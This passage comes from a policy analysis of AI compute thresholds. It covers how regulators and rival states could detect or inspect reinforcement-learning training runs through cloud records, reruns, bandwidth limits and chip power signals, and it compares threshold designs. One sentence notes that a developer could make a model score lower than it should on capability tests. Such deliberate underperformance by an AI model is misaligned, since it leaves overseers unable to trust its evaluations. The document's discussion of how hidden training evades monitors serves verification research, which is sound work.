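Companies that rent out chips can provide another check. They already record which hardware a customer uses and for how long, mainly for billing. Erben and colleagues suggest that access to tens of thousands of chips on a fast network, for long enough, would indicate a large training run. This test suits pretraining better than RL, because most of the chips used in RL don't need fast links to one another. The records also give only an upper limit on the compute used for training, and they are less independent when the cloud company and the AI developer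 belong to the same group.

To find undeclared runs, a regulator could require cloud companies to identify their large customers, as banks must. It could also map large clusters from company announcements, reporting rules and chip sales, and use satellite images and energy data to fill the gaps. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so a European regulator would need help from other governments for most of this. Erben and colleagues consider monitoring without the owner's consent most appropriate as a last resort, for actors suspected of persistent fraud, but a rival state with no inspection rights has to start with it.

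They also suggest using scaling laws in reverse, to infer a finished model's pretraining compute from its test scores. RL undermines this method. If RL gave the reference model the tenfold gain that Epoch AI estimated for reasoning models, its scores would suggest ten times its true pretraining compute. An observer could then accuse the developer of hiding a pretraining run that never took place. The scores would still be good evidence that the model was highly capable, which may be what the rival cares about.

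Whistleblowers could help detect both kinds of violation. An employee may know whether chips are being used for pretraining, RL or serving customers, which satellite images don't show. EU law already protects people who report breaches, but that is little help to a rival trying to learn about a secret state project.

### Inspecting a declared site

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would continuously verify how the chips in declared facilities are used. Governments would list the type, number and location of these chips, along with the connections between them, and update the list at least every 90 days. Article VII allows for several methods, including:

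- human inspectors and tamper-proof cameras
- declarations by the operator of what the chips are running
- rerunning some of the declared work to confirm that the declaration is accurate
- measurements of power, heat and network traffic
- limits on the speed of the chips or of the links between them

If these methods can't provide enough assurance, the chips have to be switched off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

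Rerunning is simplest for pretraining. The operator saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with the code and the order of the training data. An inspector starts from one copy, repeats the next stretch of training on trusted chips and checks whether the result matches the next copy. Small numerical differences are normal, so the parties have to agree on a tolerance.

RL requires more records than pretraining because the training material is generated during the run. The inspector needs the tasks, the rollouts, the scores and the version of the model that generated each rollout. Generation usually involves random sampling, so repeating it would produce different text. The inspector can instead run the declared model over the recorded rollout and check whether it could plausibly have produced that text. The model can process many recorded tokens at once, so checking is much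 faster than generating, as it was for the volunteers' rollouts in INTELLECT-2.

For the reference case, checking a random 1% of the rollouts and repeating 1% of the updates would take 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. At 30% utilization, that is about 13,000 chip-hours, or 18 H100s running for a month, which is a small fraction of the RL phase's 7.9 million chip-hours.

A successful rerun shows that the declared work took place, but the chips may also have done other work. The inspector therefore has to account for the rest of their time, which is harder with RL because its utilization varies so much. The reference case's RL phase would take about 2 million chip-hours at 20% utilization and about 39 million at 1%. An inspector who only knows the declared FLOP can't tell whether 8 million chip-hours is reasonable. Measuring a short sample of the same job on the same machines would narrow the range.

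### Bandwidth as a test for training

Limits on data transfer could make some of this checking unnecessary. Scher and colleagues write that, "using the algorithms of 2025", training needs much more bandwidth than inference. Chips joined by slow links could then serve customers but not train a model.

RL doesn't fit this distinction well, because generating rollouts is inference. In the reference case, a link between sites needs about 200 gigabits per second for conventional pretraining but only 1.6 for sending out new weights during RL. One of the draft treaty's tests for a single cluster is whether the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total. A link kept to that limit would be too slow for conventional pretraining but fast enough for RL.

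A limit on the links inside each site would do more, because the chips that update the model still have to exchange gradients. But inference on the largest models has also traditionally required tightly connected chips, according to Ansari's *Beyond Training*, so a limit strict enough to prevent updates could disrupt permitted work such as serving customers. Newer training methods that need less communication would make the limit even less effective, which is partly why the draft treaty would restrict research on distributed training.

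Limits on bandwidth are therefore a useful barrier to conventional pretraining, but bandwidth is a poor way to recognize RL. An inspector with access to the site could instead check whether some of the chips are updating the model's weights, which never happens when a company serves a finished model. The inspector could also check whether the model's outputs go to the trainer instead of to customers, and whether they include many attempts at the same task.

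The clearest sign may be that the weights on the generating chips keep changing. In the reference case they change about 8,000 times in 90 days, whereas a company serving a finished model would normally replace it far less often. An inspector could detect the changes by comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the weights, which are short codes that change when the weights do but don't reveal them. This works only if the fingerprints come from the weights the chips are using, so the inspector would need a trustworthy way to read the chips' memory.

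None of these signs would reliably reveal that a model is generating training data for a later one. The model's weights stay fixed during that work, which differs from customer service only in where the text goes. Similarly, Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work.

### Reading signals from the chips

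Researchers have begun to test whether a chip's electrical or software signals reveal what it is doing. The results are encouraging for distinguishing training from inference, but the workloads tested are much simpler than a frontier RL run.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program trained on these samples sorted them into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it hadn't seen. The most recognizable part of training was the weight update, when the chip draws less power because the step depends mostly on memory speed.

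Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chips' own measurements. Their data covered over 100 hours of work, including 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised. This method needs no extra equipment, but the readings pass through software the operator controls. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores an alternative for cases where an inspector trusts neither the chip nor its host computer. The alternative method infers how busy the chip is from how long test calculations and memory operations take.

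Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current during permitted work and looked for departures from it, rather than teaching a program to recognize forbidden training. An inspector using this method needs no examples of the training that an operator might try to hide.

| Source | Signal | Main result | Limits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier work cited by Ansari | Cloud and chip usage data | 95% accuracy | No systematic tests against deliberate deception |
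| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip's own telemetry | 98% accuracy on average | Detected 43% of the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current, from an external probe | 97% accuracy | Detected 48% to 88% of the hardest cases, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | Current, compared with permitted work | Flagged at least 99.9% of training samples | Could miss hidden training if the reference recordings were faulty |

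Kimpson also ran his method as a continuous monitor. It detected all 188 periods of hidden training, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. He used one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to large clusters.

His distinction between loud and silent failures is useful for any inspection system. When he left idle time out of the reference recordings, the monitor raised an alarm almost whenever the chip was idle, which an inspector would soon notice. Other faults in the recordings left the monitor quiet during both permitted work and hidden training, so it appeared to be working. Inspectors can catch some, but not all, silent failures by running known training on the chip and checking that the monitor responds.

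Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson included an RL phase. The chips that update the weights should show much the same pattern as in other training. But they make up only about 7% of the H100s in the reference case's RL phase, and the rest would probably look like ordinary inference because they are running inference. A random sample of 50 chips would have a 97% chance of including at least one that updates the weights.

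The inspector would also have to record long enough to capture a weight update. Every training sample that Gargiulo and Kulp collected contained a complete update, but the reference case takes one step every 16 minutes. If each step has one update, a five-second recording would usually miss it. A continuous monitor like Kimpson's would suit RL better.

False alarms become a serious problem at this scale. If each of 3,600 chips raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 400 an hour. Kimpson's rate comes from a single alarm and is very uncertain, but even a rate a hundred times lower would mean about 100 a day. Inspectors could reduce the number by checking whether alarms from different chips coincide. All the chips that update the reference model should do so at about the same time, whereas separate monitors would be less likely to make errors at the same time.

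### How ready the methods are

Ansari's two papers rate a wider range of methods, 20 for hardware and 20 for inference. Among the hardware methods, cloud billing records are available now, but those a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant counters that record a chip's operations, are the least developed. He cites an estimate that counters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become common enough. The counters would help with a cumulative count because they would record operations in both rollouts and updates. However, they wouldn't show whether a given answer was a rollout or a reply to a customer.

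For inference, Ansari found that 15 of the 20 methods already had a commercial basis, including token counts, customer identification and limits on use. These methods work mainly when the company running the model cooperates. Against a highly capable state running its own models, Ansari rated 17 of the 20 inadequate and 3 partly effective. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven, agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

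One of the partly effective methods is to run the model in a protected area of the hardware, which issues a signed record of the model and code used. The record could help an inspector confirm which weights produced a set of rollouts. Ansari expects that adding this method to commercial AI services will take two or three years. Cryptographic proofs could give similar assurance without revealing the model, but they still require far too much computation for frontier models.

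Ansari thinks verification hardware should make tampering evident rather than try to make it impossible, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals. This standard is easier to meet, but it assumes that someone will inspect the hardware, so a rival watching by satellite would not get this evidence.

### Missed crossings and mistaken accusations

If a rival fails to detect that a state has crossed the threshold, the project continues as though there were no trigger, and a state that expects this has little reason to stay below it. If the rival mistakenly accuses a state that stayed below the threshold, it may sabotage a permitted project and provoke retaliation. With the same evidence, making a monitor more sensitive reduces missed crossings but increases mistaken accusations.

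The number of states watching matters too, because in the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, one alarmed rival is enough to start sabotage. Suppose three rivals watch independently, and each has a 70% chance of recognizing a real crossing and a 5% chance of wrongly seeing one. All three would miss a real crossing less than 3% of the time, but at least one would raise a false alarm about 14% of the time when there was no crossing. In practice they would use much of the same evidence and might make the same mistakes, which would bring both figures closer to those for a single rival.

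An alarm does less harm if it leads to an inspection before any other response. The draft treaty provides for short-notice inspections when one government suspects another of a breach, so inspectors could compare weights, rerun part of the work or ask for the rollout records. Without inspection rights, a rival looking at the reference site would have to either ignore a possible breach or act on a power record that is equally consistent with a compliant project.

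## Ways to write a threshold that counts these phases

The wording of a threshold has to specify whether rollouts count and which model's total should include a shared teacher's compute, because better monitoring can't settle either question. At least seven designs are possible, and five questions help to compare them: what the design covers, whether a developer can measure the compute it counts before the model is finished, whether a rival can check that measurement, how the design treats divided runs, and how often it raises false alarms. A false alarm is a project that crosses the threshold without being dangerous.

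### A cumulative count

The most direct design adds up every phase that shaped the model:

total = total of the starting model + updates + rollouts + generated data + passes by teachers and judges

For a model trained from scratch, the starting total is zero. The reference case comes to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues propose counting a doubtful computation if it updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Rollouts would count because the model in training generates them. So would AlphaGo Zero's games against itself, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, compared with 10^11 for training on the move. Most synthetic data would not count, because other models could reuse it. Leaving it out would reduce the total for the successor model described earlier from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP. To cover repeated distillation,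 a rule would have to count all the compute a developer uses to generate data for its own training, whether or not it publishes the data.

Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together take less than 20% of total compute. They chose 20% because estimates from a model's design and from its hardware use typically differ by a factor of 1.4, or about 1.2 once averaged. That is reasonable when thresholds are a factor of ten apart, and a regulator could still ask for the missing figures. But in the reference case, the RL phase takes 13.5% of the total and puts the model over the threshold. The developer could leave that phase out and report 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the allowance shouldn't apply to RL.

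Taking the geometric mean of the two estimates, as Erben and colleagues recommend, can also overstate compute. If the hardware estimate assumed 30% utilization throughout, it would give 1.74 × 10^25 FLOP for the reference case, and the mean would be 1.35 × 10^25, or 29% too high. To avoid this error, developers would need to report utilization separately for RL.

A threshold needs a separate rule for shared teachers. Erben and colleagues would count a teacher's passes over the student's data but not the teacher's training. The 10-billion-parameter student described earlier would then total 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP and stay below the European threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) suggest two stricter options in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. One is to cover every student of a teacher that is itself above the threshold, even if the developer never releases the teacher.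 The other is to lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models.

The tenfold figure is at the high end of the evidence given for it. It fits Orca, a small model that learned from OpenAI's models with about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, but in another comparison the best distilled models reduced compute by only 60%. Covering all students of a covered teacher is simpler, because nobody has to divide the teacher's compute among its students, and a company that buys a teacher's outputs needs to know only whether the teacher is covered. The rule would need a minimum size for students, or it would cover tiny models that pose little danger.

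A cumulative count also needs rules for deciding which runs belong together:

- A later phase adds to the total of the version it started from, whoever runs it and whatever the new version is called.
- Separate branches don't include each other's phases.
- If a developer merges branches, the phases they share count once and all their other phases count in full.
- A dataset or a teacher's pass counts in full for every model that uses it.
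- Experiments that only inform people's decisions don't count.

Erben and colleagues recommend nearly the same rule for merging, but they would count only the largest model when a developer combines existing models into a mixture of experts. If the developer of the reference model combined its six RL specialists this way before the final run, the model's total would be 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.04 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that developers could use this rule to hide compute, although they saw no sign that anyone was doing so.

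With these rules, a developer gains nothing by dividing the RL phase into four releases. If another company does the RL, it needs the original developer's compute total, so the developer has to provide that figure with the weights. A developer can estimate the count from its own plans, but a rival would need the developer's training records. The count also misses improvements that take little compute. One round of preference training on the Allen Institute's Tülu 405B took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/80,000 of the model's total, and raised its average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2.

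### A separate limit on post-training

A rule can instead limit post-training on its own:

covered if all post-training of the model exceeds 10^23 FLOP

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses this figure, but applies it to each run rather than to the sum. The RL phase of the reference case uses fourteen times this much compute, or six times if only the updates are counted, so two governments that disagreed about whether to count rollouts would still agree that it exceeds the threshold. They might not agree under a cumulative threshold of 10^25.

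The limit also gives earlier warning. If the RL phase runs at a steady pace for 90 days, it crosses 10^23 FLOP on the seventh day, while the cumulative count doesn't cross 10^25 until the 65th. A company that trains someone else's model can also apply the limit without knowing how much compute the original developer used.

The main weakness is false alarms. Erben and colleagues estimate that ordinary fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which was only 1% of its pretraining compute but more than three times the limit. A much higher limit avoids this problem but misses most RL. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered fine-tuning only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the model had already crossed 10^26.

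The 15% limit that Pistillo and Villalobos propose is relative to the original training compute. They derive this figure from a scaling law in which prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Cutting the error by 2%, the smallest change they consider statistically reliable, takes the following increase in compute:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, or 14.4% more compute

The calculation assumes that extra compute helps as much as it does in pretraining. RL on reasoning can help far more, and Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance with 0.1% to 1% of pretraining compute. The relative limit also takes effect late. The reference case does not reach 15% until day 87 of 90, when its RL phase is 96% complete.

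A rival would struggle to check the absolute limit from outside, because at 5% utilization, 10^23 FLOP takes only about 560,000 H100-hours, or 260 H100s running for 90 days. Inspectors at a declared site could check it, as long as the rule adds up successive runs on the same model.

### Ord's two-level rule

Ord considers a rule that avoids measuring RL altogether:

covered if pretraining exceeds 10^26 FLOP, or if it exceeds 10^24 FLOP and post-training enables the model to use much more inference

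The reference model's pretraining compute is nine times the lower threshold, so the rule covers the model once its developer trains it to reason at length. Without that training, the higher threshold would apply, and the model would be well below it.

Ord favors this design because current thresholds regulate dangerous objects, whereas counting deployment inference would mean regulating dangerous uses. The two-level rule still applies to the model itself, and it would also cover systems such as OpenAI's deep research, which Ord thinks may outperform a system pretrained on 10^26 FLOP despite using less training compute.

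The rule applies whatever the size of the RL phase, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting the phase up. It can also apply before the first rollout. A rival only has to find out whether such training is taking place, which is easier than measuring it but still requires access or an informant.

It is hard to decide which post-training should qualify. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1-Zero rose from 10% to 71% on the 2024 AIME competition over 8,000 RL steps, and that training would clearly qualify. But a model fine-tuned on another model's reasoning may also learn to think at length without any RL. The rule could use a practical test, such as whether scores rise substantially when the model gets ten times as many tokens, but developers could run it only after some of the training is done.

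Ord accepts that the rule is more complex and its boundaries less clear. Another possible drawback is that the lower threshold will be the only one that matters if nearly every new model learns to reason. That threshold would cover gpt-oss-120b, at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but not gpt-oss-20b, at about 5 × 10^23. Dozens of models were already above 10^24 in mid-2025, and many of them are probably not dangerous.

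### Weighted operations

A weighted count tries to reflect how much more an RL operation can add than a pretraining operation:

effective total = pretraining + weight × RL

Suppose RL that uses 10% as much compute as pretraining is as useful as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Then 1 + 0.1 × weight = 10, and the weight is 90. At that weight, the reference case has an effective total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, which would exceed even the former American threshold.

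That figure is already too high by its own logic. A tenfold gain would put the reference model at 9 × 10^25, but its RL phase takes 16% of pretraining compute instead of 10%, and the formula assumes that the gain grows in proportion. The evidence on RL suggests that gains shrink as the phase grows. By Ord's conversion, each tenfold increase in RL is worth about a 2.2-fold increase in pretraining. If a model whose RL takes 1% of pretraining compute is the starting point, the implied weights are:

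| Growth of the RL phase, relative to pretraining | Weight for the added RL |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 13 |
| From 10% to 100% | 3 |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 0.6 |

In the last row, an extra RL operation is worth less than a pretraining operation. Both Ord's conversion and the tenfold gain are uncertain. Epoch AI's estimates of the gain from reasoning range from none to a hundredfold, which would put the weight anywhere from 0 to 990. The right weight also depends on the task, the base model and the quality of the reward model, and Epoch AI says researchers understand these interactions poorly.

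A large weight makes accounting disputes worse. If one government counts only the updates and another includes rollouts, their unweighted totals for the reference case differ by 8%. With a weight of 90, the totals are 6.3 × 10^25 and 1.35 × 10^26, so only the second exceeds 10^26. Developers would also have a strong incentive to replace RL with distillation or another method that carries no extra weight. Otherwise, the weighted count has the same strengths and weaknesses as the cumulative count it is built on. It could help a regulator decide which models to examine first, but it is a poor basis for a legal limit.

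### A threshold lowered for expected inference

Regulators can allow for inference at deployment without monitoring it, by assuming that someone will eventually run the model with a large budget:

adjusted threshold = original threshold / (inference multiple)^(1/r)

Here r is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that replace one order of magnitude of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla reports an r of 1.4. At that value, allowing for 100 times the usual inference divides the threshold by 27. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP becomes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which the reference model's pretraining alone exceeds. But the result is sensitive to r.

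| Orders of inference per order of training | Adjusted threshold (FLOP) | Reference case, all phases |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | Above |
| 1.4 | 3.7 × 10^24 | Above |
| 2 | 10^25 | Above by 4% |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^25 | Below |

The formula must also exclude inference that wouldn't benefit the model. Allowing for 10,000 times the usual inference would lower the threshold to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If models at that scale gain nothing beyond 100 times the usual inference, that threshold would cover many harmless models because of inference that wouldn't help them. The multiple should therefore be the largest one that a model can use well. That multiple varies by task and has generally grown over time, so regulators would have to lower the threshold as methods improved. Ruiloba Portilla leaves open how much inference a safe threshold should allow for.

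Pistillo and Villalobos would count the inference compute that developers use. They start from the usual amount for a model of a given size, convert any excess into equivalent training compute and add it to the training total. In their example, a model trained on 10^24 FLOP uses 10^15 FLOP per request instead of 10^11, and they treat it as equivalent to one trained on 10^26 FLOP. They describe the increase in inference compute as three orders of magnitude, but it is four. Regulators would have to monitor individual requests, including a few expensive ones among millions, and a secret project would have no reason to report them.

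A threshold lowered in advance avoids that problem. Developers know the number before training, and a rival only has to check the training compute. But without aggregation rules it has no effect on divided runs, and it causes more false alarms because it assumes someone will use every model to its full capability.

### Chip-hours per organization

A limit on chip time ignores what the chips are doing:

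covered if the organization's chips × hours in use over the past 12 months exceed a limit

The rule would convert different chips into H100-equivalents so that they can be compared. Suppose the limit is 9.4 million chip-hours, which is what 10^25 FLOP of pretraining takes at 30% utilization. The reference case, which needs 16.3 million chip-hours in total, crosses the limit on the 11th day of RL, long before its cumulative compute reaches 10^25 FLOP. Each RL operation counts six times as much as a pretraining operation because RL uses chips less efficiently. That weight depends on chip utilization and is unrelated to how much RL adds to ability, so more efficient RL software would reduce it.

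This design also covers everything else, including data generation, experiments and research agents. Splitting the work among models, phases or sites doesn't change the count. The rule would have to combine the compute of subsidiaries and contractors, such as the separate firm that ran inference for Composer 2, because a developer could otherwise lower its count by splitting the work among companies.

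Such a rule would produce false alarms, because any organization that kept about 1,070 H100s busy all year would cross the limit, even if it only served customers or ran climate models. Anthropic's reported compute spending in the first half of 2026 would buy about 4.5 billion chip-hours at $2 each, nearly 500 times the limit. The rule can be used to identify large developers, but not to detect when one of them starts a dangerous project.

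A rival can estimate chip time more easily than operations, because chip sales, buildings and power use are all direct evidence of it. The draft treaty has a related limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities. Running all year, 16 H100s provide about 140,000 chip-hours, less than 2% of what the reference case's RL phase needs.

### Capability tests and rules for developers

Compute can also serve only as a first filter:

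covered if compute exceeds a low filter and the model's test results exceed a limit

Under a filter of 10^24 FLOP, the reference model would have to be tested, and the result would decide whether further duties apply. A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes one way to set the limit. It uses principal components analysis to condense scores from many benchmarks into a few underlying measures of ability. If RL has given the reference model a tenfold gain, its scores should be similar to those of models pretrained on about 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

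The tests need to match how people could use the model, including with tools. Ord recommends assuming large inference budgets, and notes that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act already requires developers to take inference into account. Epoch AI points out that o3 did much better on a benchmark when it could use tools, with no additional training.

Capability tests raise fewer false alarms than compute counts, and dividing the training doesn't affect their results. However, they can only be run once there is a model to test. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, and use compute only because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. Their proposed treaty partly makes up for the delay by giving inspectors copies of the model during monitored runs and letting them order a pause if worrying abilities appear. A rival would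 need the same access to test a model, and even then the developer could make the model score lower than it should.

Another option is to place duties on the company. Ord suggests such rules may become more useful as laboratories keep their strongest models internal, and he sees great value in requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities and near-term plans for improving them. These rules could cover 10,000 research agents whose work isn't counted in any model's compute total. California's law already considers a developer's revenue as well as compute. A chip-hour limit could determine which companies are covered, although small companies that improve other developers' models might not be.

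### The case for a simple threshold

Defenders of a plain count of training compute can accept most of these criticisms. Their best evidence is Ruiloba Portilla's finding that the gains from inference still depend on training compute. He concludes that training thresholds remain viable, though they should allow for some gain from inference.

Erben and colleagues defend thresholds as a way to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which requires only a roughly correct ranking. If all the leading developers add similar RL phases, leaving them out barely changes the ranking. A 16% error is also small when the thresholds in use are a factor of ten apart. The European Commission can still designate a model that the count misses.

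A simple count also keeps two advantages that Heim and Koessler stress: compute can be measured early, and outsiders can verify it. Each refinement weakens at least one of these. The number of refinements also tends to grow. Besides the lower threshold for distilled models, Pistillo and Villalobos would halve the threshold for models made by adding parameters to a trained model, because this saves 20% to 76% of the compute. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition encourages designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose.

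One way to account for RL without counting rollouts is to lower the pretraining threshold. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover the reference case, which used nine times that much pretraining compute. Epoch AI objects that regularly updating the threshold would be enough only if pretraining methods were all that was improving. Developers now improve models in several other ways, so no single correction fits every model.

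Lowering the threshold also doesn't cover further training of models that already exist. Anyone can download an open model and run a large RL phase on it, and their new pretraining compute would be zero. This is the strongest reason to add a separate post-training limit, even to an otherwise simple rule.

### Which designs suit domestic law and which suit deterrence

The table compares the designs on the reference case of 90 days of pretraining followed by 90 days of RL. It uses the thresholds from the examples above and assumes that the cumulative count and the post-training limit add up compute across successive runs.

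| Design | When the reference case crosses | What it can miss | Can a rival check it? | Can dividing runs defeat it? | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative count | Day 65 of RL | Cheap improvements, deployment inference | Only with training records | No | Moderate |
| Post-training limit | Day 7 of RL | Very efficient RL, deployment inference | With inspectors | No | Many |
| Two-level rule | Start of RL | Models pretrained on under 10^24 FLOP | With inspectors or informants | Not by dividing RL | Many |
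| Weighted operations | Day 65 of RL | Methods without a weight | Only with training records | Only without aggregation rules | Unpredictable |
| Threshold lowered for inference | Day 37 of pretraining | Later RL, if only pretraining counts | Partly, from outside | Only without aggregation rules | Many |
| Chip-hours | Day 11 of RL | Small, efficient projects | Partly, from outside | Only among organizations | Most |
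| Capability tests | When tested | Abilities the tests don't measure | Only with access to the model | No | Fewest |

A domestic regulator can demand records, ask follow-up questions and correct its mistakes. It can therefore select models by their cumulative compute, use capability tests to decide how to regulate them, and impose company-wide duties for internal work. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify the regulator three to four weeks before training, when training ends and when the model is final. A large RL phase added later should require its own notice, because the first notice wouldn't cover it.

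Regulators can also change the threshold's value. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. One of their options is to keep it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run. This would give the regulator a manageable list of models, but it would work badly for deterrence, because the limit would rise whenever rivals trained larger models and so permit the race it was supposed to prevent.

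For deterrence, both sides need a fixed number that they calculate the same way, and they need to see a breach early enough to respond. A low pretraining threshold combined with an absolute post-training limit comes closest to meeting these needs. In the reference case, the post-training limit leaves nearly 84 days of RL after the crossing, compared with about 26 for the cumulative count. The governments would still have to agree on the definitions, and could attach worked examples to the treaty so that each side could check its arithmetic.

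This combination depends on inspectors. A rival observing from outside can see enough to justify asking for an inspection, but far too little to justify sabotage. Weighted operations and capability scores are even less suitable as triggers, because the two sides could disagree in good faith about the weights or the tests.

The draft treaty requires approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP, so the first breach a rival has to look for is an unapproved RL run, whatever its final size. A state that refused inspectors would give its rivals reason to suspect it, although it might only be protecting its secrets.
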